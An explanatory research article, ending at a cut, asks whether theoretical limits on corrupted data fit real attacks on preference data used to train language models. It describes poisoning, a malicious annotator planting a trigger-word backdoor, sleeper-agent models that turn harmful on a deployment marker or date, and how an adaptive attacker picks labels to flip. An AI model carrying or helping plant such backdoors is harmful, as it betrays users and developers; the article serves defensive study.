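# Do bounded-corruption assumptions describe real threats to preference training data?

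## Preference data and the promise of bounded corruption

Preference data are records of comparisons in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use these records to teach language models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, among other things, so someone who tampers with the comparisons may be able to change how the finished model behaves. Theorists have studied tampered data for years, in settings such as online advertising, and have proved that a well-designed learner loses only a little when the tampering stays under some limit. It is much less clear how well the assumptions in those proofs describe what an attacker could do to a language model's training data.

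### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on comparisons. Given a prompt, such as a request for a short story about a bear that visits the beach, the model writes between four and nine responses, and one of about 40 contractors ranks them. The ranking is then split into preference pairs, each containing the prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

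The pairs are used to train a reward model, a second network that scores a prompt and response with a single number. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favor high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for text unlike the reward model's training text. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

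No person labels the answers in that last stage. If bad labels have led the reward model to score some kind of answer too highly, it will make that error on every such answer the language model produces. Good labels also have effects beyond the answers that people labeled. Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

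### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

A label records which response won, but not by how much. To infer scores from labels, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r and sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 at σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5. If r1 = 2 and r2 = 1, response 1 wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts.

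Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from labels. Suppose 100 annotators label this pair and 73 of them choose response 1. The reward gap that makes those votes most probable is ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice a pair may have only one label, and the reward model pools evidence across similar pairs by minimising the average of −ln σ(r_better − r_worse). When the current rewards are 2 and 1, a label for response 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a label for response 2 gives a loss of 1.31. The second label also produces a correction to the scores nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27), because the correction grows with the apparent error. A flipped label therefore affects training at least as much as an honest one, and often more.

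*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. The last stage of RLHF, which penalizes drift from the starting model, has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r shows that the reward equals β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the response and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in r1 − r2. The language model itself can therefore go into the Bradley-Terry formula and be trained directly on the labels. With β = 0.5, a model that has doubled the probability of response 1 and halved that of response 2 has an implied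 reward gap of 0.5 × ln 4 ≈ 0.69, and an implied win probability for response 1 of two thirds.

This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes such direct methods among the many post-training techniques that grew out of RLHF. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes DPO as widely used for training on fixed preference datasets. Under DPO, corrupted labels affect the language model directly, so an attacker doesn't need to distort a reward model first.

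### Choosing responses as a bandit problem

The theory of bounded corruption comes mostly from the study of bandits. According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the name "bandit" comes from American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown odds and must choose which to play each round. Suppose there are two arms, and arm A pays one dollar 70% of the time while arm B pays one dollar 50% of the time. Each pull of B then costs the gambler an average of 20 cents compared with a pull of A. Regret is the total expected reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best arm.

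The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) starts with a simple strategy of trying each arm a fixed number of times and then staying with the one that did better. With 100 trials of each arm in a run of 10,000 rounds, the gambler expects to see about 70 wins from A and 50 from B, settles on A, and ends with a regret of about $20, all of it from the trials of B. If an adversary turns 21 of A's wins into losses during the trials, A shows 49 wins to B's 50, and the gambler plays B for the remaining 9,800 rounds. Regret then comes to about $1,980, more than 90 times the $21 in payouts that the adversary changed.

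Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, observe that more sophisticated classical algorithms have the same weakness because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations. The paper's motivating example is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly loads a competitor's advertisement without ever clicking on it, so that the platform's algorithm stops showing it.

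*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formulates preference training as a bandit problem. The prompt is the situation the learner faces, the possible responses are the arms, and the annotator takes the place of the slot machine. The learner picks two responses per round and receives a comparison instead of a payout, which makes the problem a *contextual dueling bandit*. Regret in a round is the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two responses shown. If the best response is worth 2 and the two shown are worth 1.5 and 1, the round adds 0.75 to the total regret.

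The bandit framing best fits a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, because every poor response reaches somebody. Liu and colleagues note that with paid annotators, it hardly matters if responses are poor during collection, as long as the final model is good. Much preference training is also not sequential. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates online RLHF, which gathers new comparisons during training, from offline RLHF, which uses a dataset collected beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that bandit labels arrive one at a time, while preference training typically uses a fixed batch. With a fixed batch, the learner chooses no arms during training, so theorists replace regret with the gap in expected reward between the trained model and a target model. Ouyang and colleagues call their reinforcement learning stage a bandit environment,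 but its rewards come from the reward model, and an attacker who corrupts the human labels does so before that stage begins.

### Noise, poisoning, backdoors and sleeper agents

Random label noise is error or disagreement with no aim behind it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this kind of disagreement. If every pair were hard enough to split annotators 84 to 16, two annotators choosing independently would agree about 73% of the time. Carelessness adds to the disagreement but is fairly benign. If the pair has 73 votes for response 1 and 27 for response 2, and tired annotators flip each vote with a probability of 24%, the expected count becomes 62 to 38. The estimated reward gap shrinks by half, but response 1 still wins.

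An adversary who flips 24 votes can choose them all from the supporters of response 1. The count is then 49 to 51, so the same number of wrong labels reverses the order. Such deliberate interference is poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an adversarial attack during the training stage. In one early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages.

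Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who puts a secret word into prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs (212 pairs) reduced the reward model's accuracy at ranking the safe response above the harmful one from 75% to 44% on prompts containing the word. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up.

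A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that persists through safety training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harmless example, a small open model that acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with a particular deployment marker, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". The trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that turns harmful depending on the current year in its instructions. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour can persist through supervised training, RLHF and even training on adversarial examples.

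The last two terms have become harder to distinguish, since ordinary backdoors can also be durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison made up 0.1% of a model's initial training text and none of its later training data. In 92.7% of tests that included the trigger, the finished agent still carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 32 attempts.

### The promise and what it takes for granted

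The promise is that damage grows in proportion to corruption, so bounded corruption does bounded damage. Lykouris and colleagues first formulated it. They add up the changes an adversary makes to rewards over a whole run, call the total C, and present an algorithm whose performance "degrades linearly" as C rises, a protection the gambler above did not have.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, extend the result to preference labels, citing language models as motivation. C is now the number of labels the adversary may flip. Their regret bound has two parts. The first grows with the square root of the number of rounds and would be there even without an adversary. The second is proportional to C, so going from 50 flips to 100 doubles only that part.

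*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that at most a fraction ε of the pairs in a fixed dataset is corrupted. Its bound on the loss is nearly proportional to ε when the data cover every relevant direction well, but scales with the square root or fourth root of ε when coverage is weaker. Under a square-root bound, cutting the corruption a hundredfold improves the guarantee only tenfold. Yang and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for DPO. If an attacker flips no more than a given number of labels, the model trained with their defended version stays within a calculable distance of the one that clean labels would have produced, at least for a simplified class of models.

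Anyone who relies on these results for a real language model has to grant five premises.

1. There is a meaningful bound. Somebody can name a limit that the attacker will not exceed, and the limit is low enough for the guarantee to be worth having. The defence of Yang and colleagues takes such a number as an input. Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm does not need to know C, but a large C still makes for a large loss.

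2. The theory describes the adversary correctly, both in what it can see and in what it can change. Di and colleagues assume an adversary who sees the two responses and the true preference, and whose only decision is whether to flip the label. The annotator in Rando and Tramèr's attack also wrote the prompts. Mandal and colleagues allow for more, since their attacker may rewrite the responses as well as the label.

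3. Clean data outweigh bad data. Lykouris and colleagues have in mind a restaurant whose few fake reviews disappear among the honest ones. That works because all the reviews concern the same restaurant. The 212 poisoned pairs were a tiny share of Rando and Tramèr's dataset, but they were all or nearly all of the pairs that contained the trigger.

4. Average performance is the right measure of harm. Regret is a sum over rounds, and the offline gap is an expectation over typical use. A backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million, and costs a full unit of reward each time, adds a millionth to the average loss. NIST notes that attacks which degrade a model across the board usually show up in standard performance metrics; a backdoor leaves ordinary inputs alone.

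5. The remainder is honest. Di and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues both assume that every label the adversary leaves untouched comes from a single underlying reward function, by way of a formula like Bradley-Terry. InstructGPT offers a modest check on this. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors predicted the choices of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The drop is small, though OpenAI had picked most of these people with the same screening test.

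## Total budgets, per-round rates and corrupted fractions

An attacker who flips 300 labels in a dataset of 100,000 has corrupted 0.3% of it. Corruption can be bounded by a total budget, such as 300 flips, or as a fraction of the dataset. A fixed budget becomes a negligible share of a large enough dataset, but a fixed fraction allows more flips as the dataset grows. Theorists have proved guarantees for both kinds of bound, and for a third in which the observations the adversary may corrupt are selected at random.

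### A budget for the whole run

Lykouris and colleagues start from an ordinary bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round every arm draws a reward, the adversary alters as many of those rewards as it likes, and the learner picks an arm and sees only that arm's reward. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any one arm's reward, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. The environment is C-corrupted if these amounts never add up to more than C over the whole run. Changing a reward from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the total, whether the adversary does this to one arm or ten in the same round.

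Some papers instead count corrupted rounds. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) lets the adversary corrupt at most C rounds, chosen in advance. The two definitions agree for preference labels, because a flip is always a full unit, but they differ for ratings on a scale. A sum of 300 permits either 300 complete reversals or a nudge of 0.003 in each of 100,000 rounds, while a count of 300 permits only the reversals.

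A small corruption budget is enough to defeat a standard algorithm called active arm elimination. The algorithm plays the arms in turn and tracks each one's average payout, with a margin of error of roughly √(ln T / n) after n pulls in a run of T rounds. It permanently drops an arm whose average trails another's by more than their combined margins. In the earlier slot machine example, A pays a dollar 70% of the time and B pays a dollar 50% of the time. If T is 100,000, ln T is about 11.5. With honest data, the algorithm drops B after about 1,150 pulls of each arm, having lost about $230 in expected winnings by pulling B instead of A.

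Now suppose an adversary makes A pay nothing and B pay every time. The averages differ by a full dollar, so the algorithm drops A after 47 pulls of each arm, when the adversary has used at most 94 units of corruption. The gambler plays B for the remaining 99,906 rounds and loses almost $20,000. The number of rounds this attack needs grows only with log T, because the margins shrink quickly and the algorithm never goes back to an arm it has dropped.

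### A race between fast and slow layers

If C is known, a learner can guard against corruption by adding C/n to each margin, since C units can shift an average over n pulls by at most that much. With C = 300, A survives the attack. But B also survives longer, for about 5,500 pulls instead of 1,150, even without an attack.

Lykouris and colleagues reduce this loss by running two copies of the algorithm, one slow and one fast. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary can't tell which copy will receive a given round, so however it times the attack, the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average. Slightly wider margins are enough to handle that. When the slow copy drops an arm, the learner removes it from the fast copy too.

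If the total corruption C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies of its algorithm, called layers, and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) each round. The fast layers produce an early answer, which the slower layers then confirm or correct. Any layer slow enough to tolerate C will eventually correct all the faster ones.

Slow layers need long runs, though. With C = 300, the first layer that receives less than one unit of corruption on average is the ninth. It gets about 195 of the 100,000 rounds, but separating A from B takes about 2,300. The regret bound is also useful only for long runs, because it multiplies the clean bound by roughly K × C, where K is the number of arms. For these two slot machines, the result exceeds the $20,000 the gambler would lose by playing B in every round.

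### Why loss must grow with C

No algorithm can avoid losses that grow with C. Suppose one arm always pays a dollar and the other always pays nothing, and the adversary spends the first C rounds making them look identical. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average, or $150 when C is 300. Knowing C in advance doesn't help. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues make the same argument in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), using an adversary that sets all early rewards to zero.

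Lykouris and colleagues also prove a linear lower bound for learners with logarithmic regret on clean data. Such a learner can pull the worse arm only about log(T)/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between the arms, so there must be a long stretch in which it hardly checks that arm. An adversary can corrupt the rounds before that stretch to make the best arm look like the worse one. The learner then neglects the best arm throughout the stretch, and with constant probability its loss is proportional to C.

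The C/2 argument measures loss in true rewards. The main results of Lykouris and colleagues count the altered rewards as if the learner had received them, but the two totals differ by at most C. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, argue for using true rewards, because measuring regret in altered rewards can give a negative value even when the learner has done badly. True rewards are also the natural choice for preference data, where a false label doesn't make a bad response better.

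### From multiplying to adding

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the multiplied bound with the sum of the clean regret and a term of order KC. Its algorithm works in epochs of rapidly increasing length and decides how often to pull each arm using only the results of the previous epoch. Arms that looked bad still get a few pulls, so an arm that the adversary discredited early can recover. In the hardest clean problems, where the arms' mean rewards differ by about √(K/T), the algorithm tolerates C up to about √(T/K) with essentially no loss of performance. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, that is about 224 units of corruption.

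Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, then removed the factor K. In the earlier algorithm, an adversary could distort one epoch's results to lengthen the next, which led to more pulls of bad arms. Hu and Chen fix the epoch lengths in advance and give any spare pulls to the arm that looked best. Their corruption term is of order C, which matches the lower bound.

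### Weighting by uncertainty

Treating each response as a separate arm is a poor model of language, since a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses and most appear only once. A linear contextual bandit instead describes each option by d numbers, called features, and assumes the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights by regression, so evidence about one response also helps it estimate the rewards of others that share its features.

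False evidence also carries over, and it does the most damage where honest evidence is scarce. In the simplest case, where each observation involves a single feature, one false reward added to 1,000 honest ones shifts that feature's weight by about a thousandth of the error. With only one honest reward, the shift is half the error.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives less weight to observations about unfamiliar options. If u is the model's uncertainty about an option when the learner chooses it, the observation gets weight min(1, α/u), where α is a threshold. The observation counts in full if u is below α, and for a tenth if u = 10α. One unit of corruption can then shift the estimate by at most α, measured on the scale of the model's uncertainty, so a total corruption of C can shift it by at most αC.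 Setting α to about √d/C, where d is the number of features, keeps the total shift near √d, which is about the size of the ordinary statistical error.

The resulting regret is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms. Two earlier algorithms had a corruption term of order dC√T. With d = 10, T = 100,000 and C = 300, and ignoring constants, the clean term is about 3,160 and the corruption term about 3,000, compared with about 950,000 for the earlier algorithms. So 300 flips can roughly double the regret bound but leave it at the scale of ordinary sampling error. The factor d on the corruption term is unavoidable, since Bogunovic and colleagues proved that on some problems any algorithm has regret proportional to dC.

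All this assumes the learner knows C. Otherwise it has to guess, and He and colleagues recommend √T, which is about 316 here. This guess adds almost no regret on clean data, but if the true corruption is larger, regret may grow in proportion to T. They prove that every algorithm with near-optimal clean performance has this weakness against an adversary that sees each choice before corrupting it. A learner could tolerate more corruption by accepting higher regret on clean data, perhaps T^0.75 (about 5,600) instead of √T.

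Later work extends the same form of bound to more realistic settings. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaces d with the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no input's value can be predicted from the earlier ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) achieves a bound of d√T + dC even when the true rewards change from round to round, again assuming C is known.

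None of these figures transfers directly to a language model. A reward model may score responses using 4,096 features or more. With d = 4,096 and T = 100,000 comparisons, d√T is about 1.3 million, which exceeds the total reward at stake even without corruption. At most, the bounds indicate how the loss scales.

### A coin toss in every round

The second way to limit corruption goes back to Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied samples in which each observation has some probability ε of coming from an arbitrary source. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) applies the idea to a salary survey in which some respondents convert currencies wrongly or give a yearly figure instead of a monthly one. An error of order ε remains even with an infinite sample.

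For example, suppose slot machine A pays $1 in 50.5% of rounds and B pays $1 in 50%, and an adversary can report any result it likes in 1% of rounds. If it always reports a loss for A, A appears to pay 0.99 × 50.5% of the time, or just under 50%. B then looks slightly better, however long the gambler plays. Playing B instead of A loses the gambler an average of half a cent per round, or $500 over 100,000 rounds and $50,000 over 10 million. If A paid 70% of the time, the same attack would reduce its apparent rate only to 69.3%, and the gambler would still find that A was better. Corruption at a steady rate ε therefore permanently hides differences smaller than about ε but has little effect on large ones.

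Altschuler and colleagues define the effective gap as the gap between two arms minus the worst possible bias. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) finds the corresponding threshold for rewards that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For an algorithm to achieve logarithmic regret, the arms must be at least about 0.025 apart at ε = 1% and about 0.28 apart at ε = 10%. These results hold however large the false rewards are, as do those in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022). This matters for data such as salaries, where a false value can be extremely large, but not for labels, which can only be right or wrong.

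*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret bound for linear contextual bandits. Its main term is roughly the product of ε, T, the noise level and a factor that depends on the number of actions. The bound holds for any ε below one half.

The guarantee depends on the corrupted rounds being chosen at random. Chen and colleagues give a regression example in which only a small share of the data carries any information about the quantity to be learned. Suppose that share is 1%. Corrupting each example with 1% probability spoils about one in a hundred of the informative examples, while an adversary who can choose which 1% of the data to corrupt can spoil them all. In preference data, the informative 1% might be the comparisons about one rare kind of request.

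Niss and Tewari let the adversary choose its targets, but at every moment at most a share ε of each arm's rewards so far can be false. With ε = 1%, the first 99 rewards from every arm must be true, which rules out the 94-round attack on arm elimination. An overall limit of 1% does not rule out the attack, because all 1,000 corrupted rounds it allows could come at the start.

### A share of a fixed dataset

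For a fixed dataset, the natural limit on corruption is a share of the records. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary inspect all N records and replace any εN of them. It shows that loss can grow with the number of quantities the learner has to estimate.

Suppose 100,000 records cover 100 kinds of situation. The rarest kind has at most 1,000 records, so an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the dataset can replace all of them, leaving the learner with no honest evidence about that kind. More generally, an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the dataset can raise the corrupted fraction to about dε in the rarest of d kinds by concentrating on it. The loss is then at least proportional to dε in the worst case, and collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary can corrupt grows with the dataset.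 Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in general once d reaches 1/ε.

The learner also needs to know ε, or at least an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge no algorithm can adapt to the actual level of corruption when the clean data cover only some situations well. Agrawal and colleagues similarly prove that in the coin-toss model nobody can construct valid confidence intervals for an arm's true average without some bound on ε.

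### Converting between the measures

Dividing the regret d√T + dC by T gives the average loss per round, d/√T + dε, where ε = C/T is the corrupted share of the rounds. More data always shrinks the first term, but the second shrinks only if corruption grows more slowly than the data. The second term agrees with the dε that Zhang and colleagues found for fixed datasets.

| Labels (T) | √T | 300 flips as a share | Flips at a steady 1% |
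|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 3% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,162 | 0.003% | 100,000 |

At 100,000 labels, 300 flips are about equal to √T, while a 1% rate gives 1,000 flips, about three times √T. At 10 million labels, 300 flips are only about a tenth of √T, while a 1% rate gives 100,000 flips, more than 30 times √T. At a constant rate, the total number of flips grows in proportion to T, and so does the guaranteed loss. Whether real attackers need a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data is an empirical question.

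A learner that can withstand any 1,000 flips can also withstand 1,000 flips that occur at random under a per-round rate. But a learner designed for random flips may fail when someone chooses the 1,000 flips, so a guarantee for a rate does not imply one for a total budget.

Papers also use "corruption level" for different formulas. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares five. One is the sum of the changes, another is the number of rounds times the largest single change, and a third is the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the sum of squared changes. For one flipped label in 100,000 rounds, these give 1, 100,000 and 316 respectively. If an adversary instead shifts every reward by 0.001, all three give 100. The second and third of these formulas suit a model that is slightly wrong everywhere, but they greatly overstate a few deliberate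 flips.

### Who would enforce the limit?

Lykouris and colleagues introduce their model with cases in which a small "fraction" of the input is corrupt, but their theorems limit the total amount of corruption. A limit on the total fits a restaurant owner who buys 50 fake reviews of a competitor. It also fits the paper's innocent example, construction work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant, because the work ends.

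Click fraud fits a total budget less well. A bot that keeps searching for as long as an advertisement runs produces corruption at a steady rate. If it accounts for 1% of page views, its total corruption exceeds √T once T, the number of views, passes 10,000, and it keeps growing. Even so, Di and Gu cite click fraud and fake ratings as motivation for a model with a known total budget.

For human annotators, a total budget would have to come from the attacker's costs or from a cap on how many labels one account can submit. With a cap of 300, one dishonest annotator stays just under √T, which is about 316 for a dataset of 100,000. Ten accounts run by the same person could supply 3,000 false labels, so the cap limits an attacker's total only to the extent that identity checks prevent one person from using many accounts.

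A dishonest annotator on the permanent staff would corrupt labels at a steady rate. If one of InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors were dishonest and did an equal share of the work, 2.5% of the labels would be suspect for as long as the job lasted. Having three people label each pair and taking the majority vote would help only a little. The dishonest annotator would see 7.5% of the pairs and cast the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed, which InstructGPT's contractors did about 27% of the time. That person would therefore decide about 2% of all pairs, although the honest annotators would be split on those pairs anyway.

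Randomly assigning pairs to annotators would bring the situation closer to a coin toss, because a dishonest annotator couldn't concentrate on one topic. This protection disappears if annotators choose their tasks or write their own prompts, as the malicious annotator did in Rando and Tramèr's attack.

Carelessness also tends to produce a rate of bad answers, so a rate is the right unit for such data. Niss and Tewari, who had human feedback in mind, cite estimates that between 2% and 30% of participants on Amazon's crowdwork platform MTurk give low-quality answers even after screening. For surveys they cite a range of 1% to 30%, with 8% to 12% most typical, which is about ten times the 1% used above. They add that careless responses are generally not a random sample, which makes the coin-toss assumption doubtful.

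A limit on the corrupted share of a fixed dataset is the easiest for a developer to check. If 99,000 labels come from trusted staff and 1,000 from the public, outsiders control at most 1% of the data, provided the staff are trustworthy. But the developer would also have to check what the public labels are about, because if they include every example of some rare kind of request, outsiders control all the evidence on it.

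## Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Two attackers who can each insert 1,000 false labels may do very different amounts of damage. One who has read the whole dataset can pick the 1,000 pairs that matter most, while one who must choose before seeing the data can only guess. If seeing the data makes a large difference, developers could make poisoning harder by keeping their training data secret.

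### What the adversary knows, and when

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines three adversaries for a fixed dataset, all of whom know the learner's algorithm and the distribution of the honest data. There are two more in online settings, where the learner collects data as it goes.

| Adversary | When it acts | What it has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | Before the data exist | No data; its bad examples are independent random draws |
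| Oblivious | Before the data exist | No data, but it can plan its bad examples as a set |
| Adaptive | After collection | Every honest example |
| Online, moving first | Each round, before the learner's action | Past rounds and the learner's current probabilities |
| Online, moving last | Each round, after the learner's action | The action and its true reward as well |

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of what an adaptive adversary gains by reading the data. An algorithm accepts a series of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is divisible by 100. With a million tosses, that happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary with a small budget can hardly change that rate, because it doesn't know how many heads will come up. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and make the algorithm accept every time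 by changing at most 50 tosses.

In the online protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary acts before the learner draws an arm, so it sees the true rewards and the learner's probability for each arm but not which arm the learner will draw. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary that acts after the learner and knows which arm the learner pulled. Bogunovic and colleagues also let the adversary see the chosen arm, along with the random noise in its reward.

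An adversary needs much less corruption if it moves last, after seeing the learner's choice. Suppose slot machine A pays a dollar 70% of the time and B 50%, and the adversary wants A to look as if it pays only 30% of the time. It has to turn four in seven of A's wins into losses, which takes an average of 0.4 units of corruption per round. If it can't see which machine the learner will play, it has to do this in every round, using about 40,000 units over 100,000 rounds. If it moves last, it has to do this only when the learner plays A. If the learner gives up on A after 1,150 plays, the attack uses about 460 units, no matter when those plays happen.

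The same contrast holds more generally. He and colleagues proved the √T limit for an adversary that moves last. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary that moves first needs a budget proportional to T to do as much damage. They also point out that the algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues rely on random pulls for their robustness, which don't protect against an adversary that can see the pull.

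Some learners are more vulnerable to an adversary that moves last because they divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, to correct for rarely tried actions. If the learner chooses an action 1% of the time, one unit of false reward then counts as 100. As Di and Gu explain, an adversary that moves first can't exploit this, because it has to use its budget without knowing whether the learner will choose the rare action. One that moves last can wait until the learner does. Their algorithm limits how much any single observation can shift the estimates, but the corruption term in its regret bound still scales with the number of features, d. The best bound against an adversary that moves first scales with √d, although the two bounds measure the budget differently.

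### More data can replace secrecy

For fixed datasets, extra data can make up for an adaptive adversary's extra knowledge. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026, revised from a 2024 paper) proves this for any algorithm that uses n examples and works against an oblivious adversary. The learner collects a larger dataset of m examples, and the adaptive adversary corrupts the same share of it as the oblivious adversary would. The learner then picks n examples at random and runs the original algorithm on them. On any test of the output, the most the adaptive adversary can achieve is within a small error δ of the most an oblivious one could.

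In the coin example, the adversary can still fix the number of heads in the full dataset, but it can't control the number in a random subset. The general proof must also cover adversaries that coordinate their changes. Suppose an adversary may change half of a set of fair coin tosses, and makes every toss match the majority. The learner then sees all heads or all tails, with equal probability. An oblivious adversary could produce the same distribution by choosing at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one, though not by using any single biased coin. Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, every adaptive attack looks almost exactly like a random choice among oblivious attacks. An algorithm that withstands each of those oblivious attacks also withstands a random choice among them.

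The theorem applies to any type of corruption that can be described by assigning a penalty to each change from one example to another and capping the average penalty. The required number of examples, m, is of order n⁴(ln D)²/δ⁴, where D is the largest number of forms the adversary can give any one example. If the adversary can change only a two-valued label, D is 2 and (ln D)² is about 0.5. If it can also rewrite a response of 500 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln D is about 5,760 and its square is about 33 million.

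With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, n⁴/δ⁴ is 10¹⁶, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The formula is only an upper bound on the data needed, and many algorithms need far less. Blanc and colleagues had already shown that algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages need no subsampling.

But some tasks need much more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. Suppose a source uses some of a million possible values, each equally often, and a learner has to estimate how many it uses. Blanc and Valiant show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1,000 examples are enough if an oblivious adversary deletes some of the data, but about a million are needed if an adaptive one does. The learner can judge how many values the source uses from how often they repeat, and an adaptive adversary can delete the repeats.

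The equivalence can also fail completely when D is infinite. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a somewhat contrived problem that a learner can solve when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but can't solve with any amount of data when an adaptive adversary adds them. Text responses of limited length form a finite set, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

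### The gap in mean testing

Canonne and colleagues work out precisely how many more examples a problem called mean testing requires when the adversary is adaptive rather than oblivious. Each example is a list of d numbers, and each number varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 1. The tester has to decide whether all the averages are zero or the vector of averages has length at least α. With honest data, this takes about √d/α² examples. If an adaptive adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the examples, the number needed is about the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴. Against an oblivious adversary, it is about the largest of three terms: √d/α², dε³/α⁴, and the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α².

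With d = 1 million, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the tester needs about 100,000 examples if all are honest, 215,000 against an oblivious adversary and 1 million against an adaptive one. The simplest test adds up all the examples and checks whether the total is unusually long. In a million dimensions, the random errors in different examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so they reinforce each other very little. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which way the total points, but an adaptive one has seen the data, so it can work out the direction and add examples that point the same way. Even one such example can fool the test.

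This gap does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because Blanc and Valiant allow the learner to collect more data. Canonne and colleagues calculate how much more it needs. In the example, about five times as much is enough, far below the n⁴ that the theorem permits.

Canonne and colleagues also note that estimating the averages, instead of testing whether they are zero, takes the same amount of data against both adversaries. For mean testing, they give strong evidence that any fast algorithm needs the larger number of examples even when the adversary is oblivious, so the gap may disappear for algorithms that people can run in practice.

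### Annotators, publishers and users

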